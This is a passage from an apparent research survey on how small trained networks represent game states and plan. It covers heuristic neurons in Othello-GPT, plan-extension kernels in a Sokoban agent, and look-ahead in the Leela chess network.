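Probes can read the current board position from Othello-GPT's activations. They work best when they label each square as blank, "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on layer 5, and they were right 99.4% of the time. After the researchers erased the directions these probes relied on, new probes did no better than guessing, so the network seems to represent the board in only one form at that layer.

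That form is also fairly regular. Separate probes for 64 squares and three labels need 98,304 numbers. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reached about the same accuracy with 56,582 by giving each square and each label its own code and combining the two (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*). When they edited the activations to encode a different board, the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the new board almost perfectly.

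The board representation is therefore easy to find and change. The computation that produces it turned out to be much messier.

### A rule that misfires

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to reverse-engineer that computation in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Working out which squares are blank was a simple part of it, because a square outside the centre is blank unless someone has played there. A working note by the team, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces how attention in the earliest layer carries forward information about which squares have been played.

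Working out who owns a disc is harder, because discs can flip many times. Another of the team's notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines one rule in detail. If someone has just played A4, on the edge of the board, and the next two squares towards the centre, B4 and C4, are not blank, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because a move at A4 often captures discs along that line, and they then belong to the opponent of whoever moves next.

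Individual neurons, the units in the feed-forward part of each layer, carry out the rule:

1. When someone plays A4, neuron 260 in layer 0 (the earliest layer) becomes active and pushes neuron 421 in layer 1 to do the same.
2. If B4 is still blank, neuron 377 in layer 0 also becomes active and holds neuron 421 back. Attention prevents this if B4 appeared earlier in the game.
3. If neuron 421 becomes active, it moves the estimates for all three squares towards "theirs".

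The rule is sometimes wrong, because a move at A4 can capture discs along the edge or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games in the note, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs". In six of these games, one of the two squares was blank, and neuron 421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one was "mine", but the neuron still activated and pushed the estimates in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake. In one game, the estimates for both squares were "theirs" in layer 2, uncertain in layer 3 and "mine" in layer 4.

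The rule also explains only a small part of the network's behaviour. In the first position studied, neuron 421 accounted for about 37% of the change in the estimate for C4, and the move at A4 accounted for about 60% of that neuron's activity. Multiplying these gives about 22% as the rule's share of the change. Two other neurons with similar effects contributed roughly another 30%. Lin and colleagues conjectured that the network computes the whole board by adding up a great many such rules, but they were extrapolating from a few examples.

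### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The evidence is broader for the later layers, which turn the board into a list of legal moves. A move is legal if at least one suitable pattern extends from the empty square, such as two opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. An empty square with d squares between it and the edge in some direction has d − 1 possible patterns in that direction (none if d is 0). The whole board has 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total.

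Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a group of these patterns is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 only if the neuron has no misses and no false alarms. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each respond to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns at an F1 score above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move raised the coverage to 90.6%.

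Each neuron has only a small effect. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of its move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the network was trained on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because some squares, such as corners, are never legal in the first few moves.

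The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out a short algorithm running alongside them. The network's errors fit this guess. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. This probability rose over the course of a game and reached 7.1% at move 58. A program that follows the rules of Othello would be as reliable at move 58 as at move 5. Fallible heuristics could well do worse after many disc flips, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether this causes the increase.

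### How much the rules explain

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to each neuron. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

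These trees give a rough estimate of the length of a rule-based description. A tree of this depth has up to 15 questions and 16 final answers. Choosing each question from the 320 available takes about 8 bits, and if each answer also takes 8 bits, the tree needs about 250 bits. All 913 trees then take about 29 kilobytes, some 30 times less than the same neurons' incoming weights at 16 bits per weight. But a program that finds the legal moves would fit into about 1 kilobyte, and the trees cover less than half of the neurons in one layer.

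When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees that described them, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced its accuracy. The researchers also chose two patterns that could each make the same move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. On squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where its legality depended on the targeted pattern, compared with 8% of positions where it depended on the other pattern.

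The rules therefore have a quite specific effect on the network's predictions. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. They mention circuits that Jim Maar described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). These circuits track changes of ownership across the board from move to move, and they do not fit the form of a local rule. "Bag of heuristics" describes much of the later layers well, but it is less well established for the layers that compute the board state.

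### Whether a transformer could do better

A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report doubted that a network like Othello-GPT could use the short algorithm. To calculate which discs a move flips, the network needs the board as it was before the move. But it finishes computing that board only in its later layers, and the early layers cannot use it when they process the next move, because information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A separate component that calculates all the flips would have the same problem, since it would need its own past results as inputs. The ordinary procedure also takes up to 60 updates in sequence, and the network has only eight layers. Another commenter, who had also looked for the best algorithm under these constraints, thought that a bag of heuristics might be close to the best.

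The network's simple mechanism for blank squares supports this reply, because whether someone has played on a square does not depend on a chain of earlier results.

Theory also gives the reply some support. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot track certain changing situations over sequences of unlimited length. But Othello games are short, so this does not rule out an exact method for them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a shortcut for tracking a repeatedly shuffled list. The network combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which would handle 60 shuffles in six rounds. This works because two shuffles in a row amount to another shuffle, which is no harder to write down. But the effect of an Othello move depends on the board,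 and there is no obvious short way to write down what several moves together would do to every possible board.

The transformer's architecture may not be the only obstacle, because recurrent networks, which can carry the board forward from move to move, were not reliably organised around it either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave random labels to Othello boards and trained several kinds of network on a few examples. They then measured whether each network gave the same answer when different move orders led to the same board, and different answers for different boards. On these two measures, each with a maximum of 1, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, a simple recurrent network 0.63 and 0.80, and an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, 0.56 and 0.61. This evidence is indirect, because the test measures how networks adapt to a new task,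 not how they compute legal moves.

The training objective may be part of the explanation. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the full board, and found that when the networks got the board wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the right one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found that Othello-GPT represents squares better if they affect the next move. Training directly rewards the network for getting those squares right. The network learns the other squares only because later moves may depend on them and because it uses the same weights throughout the game.

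The model's size may also matter. Othello-GPT could store about 50 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so it has plenty of room for separate rules. Lin and colleagues noted that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games, and suggested training smaller networks on Othello to see whether they learn something more algorithmic. Large language models have far more to learn relative to their size, so they may be under more pressure to reuse procedures.

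Another commenter questioned whether a bag of heuristics and a short algorithm are alternatives. An ordinary program compiled to run all its checks at once would look like a mass of unrelated local tests, but it would still have a short description if a short rule could generate all the tests. The 1,036 patterns have such a rule, since they follow from one sentence about lines of discs. Nobody has found a similar rule that generates the network's ownership rules, with all their overlaps and corrections. Even for the patterns, an engineer would have to alter hundreds of neurons to change what counts as a legal line.

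### The heuristics hypothesis

The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends this picture to neural networks in general. Its "heuristics hypothesis" is that networks consist of simple local functions, such as looking up a fact or checking whether two features are both present, and generalise by combining these functions in new ways. Under this hypothesis, networks could still search and plan, but they would build these abilities from heuristics. The essay's author guesses that explaining one pass through a network might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, and that other AI systems could help sort them.

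The essay acknowledges that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because any computation can be broken into simple steps if the number of steps is unlimited. It also warns that researchers will tend to collect evidence for simple heuristics because these are easier to find than complex structures. The essay quotes a more testable version from Rohin Shah, who expected heuristics to become more general as AI systems grew more powerful, but not to separate into an objective, a world model and a search.

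Whether this would refute the claim that planning is compact depends on how much the network reuses its heuristics. Crafty's search also consists of simple machine instructions, but it has a short description because the same instructions run in every position. A network's planning could be compact in the same way if a few heuristics proposed actions and compared outcomes in every situation. If each heuristic was instead tied to particular squares, like the A4 rule, the number of rules would grow with the variety of situations. The planner would then have a long description, and its goal might be spread across thousands of rules.

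Even then, developers might find a single place that controls which rules apply. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with different rules, such as one in which a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. The networks used largely the same board representation for both games in a mixture, and a small circuit in the middle layers tracked which game was in progress. By changing the activations there, the researchers could make a network apply either game's rules to an opening that was legal in both. A planner made of heuristics could have a similar switch between goals, but it would only select among rules the network had already learned. Developers could not use it to give the planner an entirely new goal.

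## Sokoban: a planner partly read out of a small network

A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban needs to plan to do well, and its design lets it repeat the same computation many times. Othello-GPT's training did not require planning, and its eight layers left little room for such repetition. Researchers have traced much of the Sokoban network's planning to particular weights, which makes it the strongest case so far for a compact planner that arose from training alone.

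### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level (a single puzzle) unsolvable. The rules fit into a few sentences, but *SokoBench* (2026) notes that the game is PSPACE-complete. This means that solving it on boards of any size is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

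Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that nobody gave the network a simulator of the game or a search algorithm. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when given more time to compute. They argued that their network did all three.

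In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released a version with 1.29 million parameters. It was trained on 10×10 levels with four boxes and four targets. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations, with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer applies a small table of weights, called a kernel, to the 3×3 block around it. The kernel is the same for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each round is called a tick. The network carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan while it plays.

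### Evidence that it plans

When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait for six steps at the start, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The extra computing time helped most on levels with long solutions, and on levels where putting a box on the nearest target early blocks the rest of the solution. The network also learned to gain time on its own by walking in a circle on some levels before it touches a box, even though it loses points for every step. Making it wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles.

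In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a separate DRC network and looked for plans inside it. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at one square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another probe predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, yet both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate while the agent waited.

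To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed its activations so that the probe's output would be "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, which had a short and a long route for pushing a box, the agent did so in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

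Bush and colleagues also watched individual plans form. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. This looked like bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

Researchers have found the plans easier to detect than to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues, who used similar probes in 2024, considered the evidence for a plan conclusive but found "very little evidence" for search. They could not find several plans represented at the same time, or any values that might be used to choose between them. AI agents studying a Sokoban network showed a similar pattern. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents with no internet access a trained network and asked them whether it planned. On average,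 the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings of Bush and colleagues, and did best on those about probes. They missed the finding that the network plans from both ends of a route. Their score may also overstate their ability, because the models behind the agents could have seen the original paper in training.

### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the weights of the 2024 network. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75, including 59 that store future moves, which they call path channels. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Twenty path channels store box pushes in one direction, ten store the agent's own steps, and the rest combine several directions.

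One box may have to cross a square rightwards now, and another may have to cross it downwards later. The network stores these pushes in separate channels, one for roughly the next 10 steps and one for steps 10 to 50. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. Changing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Changing the agent channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier agent probe. The agent channels have less effect because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

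The researchers also tested whether the network needs the plans it carries over from earlier moves. They replaced the stored activations with ones the network computed from the previous position alone. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Replacing the activations in a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

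### How a plan grows

The value h of a channel at one square is approximately

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes i, j and o by applying kernels to the picture of the board, to the layer below and to its own earlier activations. The value of j lies between 0 and 1, and i and o lie between −1 and 1. The formula leaves out some of the network's memory from earlier moves. Removing that memory made the network about 21% worse, so the formula isn't exact.

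Planning then works as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board place short pieces of plan at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time. If a box is going to move right from one square, it will arrive on the next square to the right, so a forward kernel activates "box right" there too. A backward kernel does the reverse from the target, activating the square from which the box would have to come.
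3. Weaker kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's.
4. Extension stops when a piece reaches a target or an obstacle.
5. At an obstacle, o can become negative, which makes h negative as well. The extension kernels then carry the negative value back along the path and erase it.
6. If several directions are active on the same square, their short-term channels suppress one another until only the strongest is left.
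7. The agent's channels copy the planned pushes, shifted so that the agent stands behind the box, and find a way to get there. Four other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, which becomes the next move.

When the board changes after a move, the kernels that read it erase the step that the agent has just taken.

The extension kernels contain knowledge that a hand-written planner would keep in its transition model, which predicts the result of each action. For example, they encode the rule that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Training put this rule into the weights without anyone programming it, because plans that follow it earn more points.

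### A level with two equal routes

One of the team's levels has a single box, with the target below and to the right of it. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

By the second tick of the first step, parts of both routes are visible in the channels, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. Over the following ticks, the kernels extend these parts forwards from the box and backwards from the target. By the last tick of the second step, "down" is dominant on the box's square. The two routes are equally good, but "down" becomes dominant because the kernel through which it strengthens itself has slightly larger weights than the one for "right". The extension kernels spread the result along the route and stabilise it.

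In a level of the same kind, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, which confirms that the network uses these kernels to choose between them.

### Backing out of a dead end

In a larger, 20×20 level, the network withdraws a plan. Working backwards from the target, the plan reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the plan continues up, turns at a wall and then hits another. Negative activation forms there and spreads back along the path, weakening it at the junction until the alternative takes over. The new path then connects with the part of the plan extending from the box.

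Taufeeque and colleagues then forced the activations near the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activations. Making those activations positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

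### Boards on which plans fade

The account also explains why the network fails on some large levels. The network's final layer accepts only 10×10 boards, so the team replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action from the channels. The network could then play on boards of any size, and it solved many levels larger than any in its training. But it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 and on 30×30 and 40×40 versions of the dead-end level.

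The reason was visible in the path channels, where activations on the 40×40 board weakened as the plan grew and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had never required longer plans. The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the channels by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40.

Such a small change matters because its effect compounds with each square. As a simplified example, suppose each extension passes on 80% of a plan's strength. After 15 squares, about 3.5% is left (0.8¹⁵). Multiplying by 1.2 raises the rate to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so activations would grow with every square. When the researchers used a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

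The repair is good evidence for the account, because a wrong explanation of the failure would probably not have led to such a simple fix. But changing only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than changing all the kernels that update the channels, so plans may also depend on channels whose role is less clear.

### What is still unexplained

In the published version of the study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), the researchers say they "partially reverse-engineer" the network. Twenty-one channels have no label. Some of them seem to matter on harder levels, and the team calls them heuristics. The researchers also don't know how plans tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, which happens when the two are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart.

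The account also doesn't cover how the network coordinates several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, deals with another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Nobody has found the mechanism that determines when it switches. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

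The basic mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points, and suppression between directions in most of them. In the original network, this suppression developed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Gradient descent therefore got past the half-finished stage that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

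### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as considering many plans, evaluating them by their predicted outcomes and picking the best. Playing better with more computation is not enough to meet this definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on an earlier experiment at the same organisation, FAR AI, describes a recurrent network that learned to solve small mazes and could then be run on larger ones. The network blocks off dead ends until only the path remains, so it never has to compare complete routes.

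The Sokoban network comes closer. It develops alternative routes, extends those routes using the effects of moves, rejects the ones that hit walls and settles on one. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, written while he was still trying to reproduce the 2019 network, Garriga-Alonso guessed that such a network would contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe could read. The path channels turned out to combine plan and evaluation, since the same activation stores a move and determines whether it survives.

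But this activation is a poor measure of how good a plan is. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, because that route reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route instead had three squares left, the network chose the shorter one. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects sooner, without comparing the routes' lengths.

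The network also treats each box separately. A conventional search program would represent the whole position after a series of moves, with every box in its new place, and then evaluate it. Nobody has found a representation of such a position inside the network. Bush and colleagues sometimes saw the network change which box it would push to which target, so it must take some account of how the boxes affect one another, but these examples don't show how.

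The researchers describe their result with different degrees of confidence. The 2025 paper presents the network as proof that a trained agent can be a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimizer. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer but say they can identify only "sort of a value function". The published abstract more cautiously calls what the network learned a "planning-like algorithm". By the strict definition, the network probably searches for routes for individual boxes and chooses between them crudely. The evidence that it compares complete solutions to a level is much weaker.

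Hubinger and colleagues also require an optimizer to represent its objective internally. The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, and its backward planning starts there, but the rule that boxes belong on targets appears to be part of the kernels that start, extend and stop plans. Nobody has identified a separate goal representation that could be changed to another goal, such as pushing boxes into corners, although researchers have tried to change the goals of other small agents.

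### How compact the planner is

The final layer contains about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million parameters, and does little except turn the finished plan into a move. The 135-parameter probe that replaced it on larger boards chose the same action 77.9% of the time. About half a million parameters remain for the planning. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1 megabyte, about 24 times the size of Crafty's search file. The seven steps above are far shorter, but nobody could turn them into a program that plays the same moves, because they omit how the network chooses the next box. The planner's true description length is therefore still unknown.

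More than half of the channels are path channels, and they are spread over all three layers, so the planner is not confined to a small part of the network. The plan is easy to find because its form is regular, with each direction in its own channels and each move at its own place on the grid.

Some of this regularity comes from the network's design. The same kernels apply to every square, so a rule tied to particular squares, like Othello-GPT's A4 rule, could hardly form in these layers. The same weights also run at every tick, so the network can extend a long plan with the kernels it uses for a short one. This design strongly favoured a procedure that works everywhere, though what the kernels should do still had to be learned in training.

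Experiments with related networks support this. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with and without activations carried over between moves, giving both kinds the same amount of computation per move. Agents with carry-over needed only two to four layers to reach their best scores. Those without it scored worse, and with the largest computation budget they were still improving at 16 layers. Using the probes of Bush and colleagues, Anokhin and colleagues found that a two-layer agent with carry-over started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves, so it could make up for having fewer layers by using them more often. Recurrence may not be essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrence.

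Sokoban also leaves out the hardest part of the original question, which is separating the planner from a long tail of knowledge. The network has to know how boxes move, what walls do and some tricks for avoiding trouble, but it doesn't have to learn openings or facts like the name of an actor's mother. A chess network, in which researchers have also found some look-ahead, has many more patterns to learn.

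## Chess: look-ahead in a network full of learned patterns

Chess rewards planning, as Sokoban does, but strong players also know many patterns. A network could play well by relying on either or both. Researchers have studied this mostly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). For each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and a prediction of the result. The search program uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore and the predictions to judge the positions it reaches. It then plays the move it has explored most. The search program is ordinary human-written code, like Crafty's. The open question is what the network does when it has to choose a move alone, in a single pass through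 its layers.

The version that most researchers have studied, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, still plays very well without any search, with a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Its training may encourage look-ahead, because it learned to predict which moves the search program would explore most. But unlike the Sokoban network, it cannot run the same layers several times, so any look-ahead has to happen in one pass through its 15 layers.

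### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept those that a stronger Leela network could solve but a weaker one could not. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. The network scores a move using only the activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the researchers guessed that it would store future moves on those squares too.

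To test this, they made a small change to each board that greatly altered the stronger network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then ran the stronger network on the original board, but replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square they had changed and the landing square of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% only to 37%.

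The researchers also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, often carries some of this information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. A single number in this head controls how much passes between the two squares. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

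Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. On longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square, which should hide that move's consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

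These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They give less evidence about how often it does this. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. In a post about the project, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner writes that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

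### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post suspected that the network merely recognises patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good if the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. A network like this would also need information about h4, so patching that square would harm it too. In the commenter's view, the real difference is that look-ahead, unlike pattern recognition, would work on combinations that never occurred in training.

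Jenner instead saw a continuous spectrum. What a network learns about that bishop could apply only to those exact squares, to any rook mate on the h-file, or to every mate that a piece can block. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle because some of the same attention heads matter in a broad range of positions.

The commenter then tried the network on problems by chess composers, which look unlike positions from real games. Out of 193,704 problems from a German association's website, 1,895 followed the normal rules and had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves. The network chose the correct first move slightly more than half the time, and it solved longer mates more often than short ones. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. The commenter argued that a network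 calculating the mates should have found short ones more easily and predicted a win once it had found one. The commenter concluded that look-ahead might help occasionally, but that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of the network's success.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. He said the network may have found many first moves partly by luck, because they looked natural. To avoid such cases, his team had discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. But he thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

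The surprising result about length may come from the choice of problems, since composers probably give short mates less obvious first moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer and stronger Leela network on mates from Lichess. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. Limited look-ahead could explain this decline, but longer mates may also be harder to recognise as patterns.

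Experiments with other networks suggest that whatever they learn can be fairly general. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy the moves of the chess program Stockfish, after removing from its training data every board with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. The network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such sets from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. But on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time.

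In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of the board. It was right on 46.3% of puzzles with sacrifices, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked on 16.4%. Neither experiment tested whether the network represents future moves internally, so general patterns could explain both results. But the results make it unlikely that such networks have to learn every combination separately.

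### One line or several

Jenner points out in his post that a network could look ahead without searching. It could follow one promising line and, if that turns out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe. The 2024 experiments did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) first examined how far ahead the network looks along a single line of play. He repeated the experiments for the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third move also does so from later moves. It responds most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, whether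 this happens immediately or two turns later. This supports Jenner's view that parts of the mechanism are general. But in some kinds of puzzle no single head matters much, and another head seems more important in long puzzles that do not end in checkmate.

Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good lines roughly equal probabilities. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so later moves in both lines affect the choice. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, which means that lowering the score of one line raises the probability of the other. The network could produce this effect by scoring each line separately. Cruz says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

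Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network. They approximated its layers with features, units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. For the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features (7% of all the features on either list). When the network strongly favoured one move, they shared only about 3.

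They call this parallel reasoning, and it shows that the network works on several moves at once. But because the network scores each move from that move's start and end squares, different moves would probably involve different features even if it used only learned patterns. The features also confirm that the network looks ahead along a single line of play. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, features for a rook attack on h4 help the network choose the knight move to g6.

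Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but nobody has traced this the way researchers traced competing routes in the Sokoban network's path channels.

### Correct solutions that the network discards

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the choice at a middle layer was right but the final output was wrong.

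They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them. Probes still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the link from the third move back to the first again had a large effect. So the network was still looking ahead, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and it mostly played a quiet move instead.

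The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. They shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The network had probably learned a preference that is sensible in most of its training positions. The training objective did not cause the failures, because Leela's search program spent an average of 93.1% of its exploration on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. A further difficulty, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), is that a network playing without search reaches different positions from those in its training games, where search chose the moves.

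Lin and colleagues describe an extreme case in the newer network. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a white pawn that played no part in the mate raised the probability to 91.7%. The pawn had been protecting the queen, so the network apparently treated the queen as safe where it was.

### Whether look-ahead can be separated from patterns

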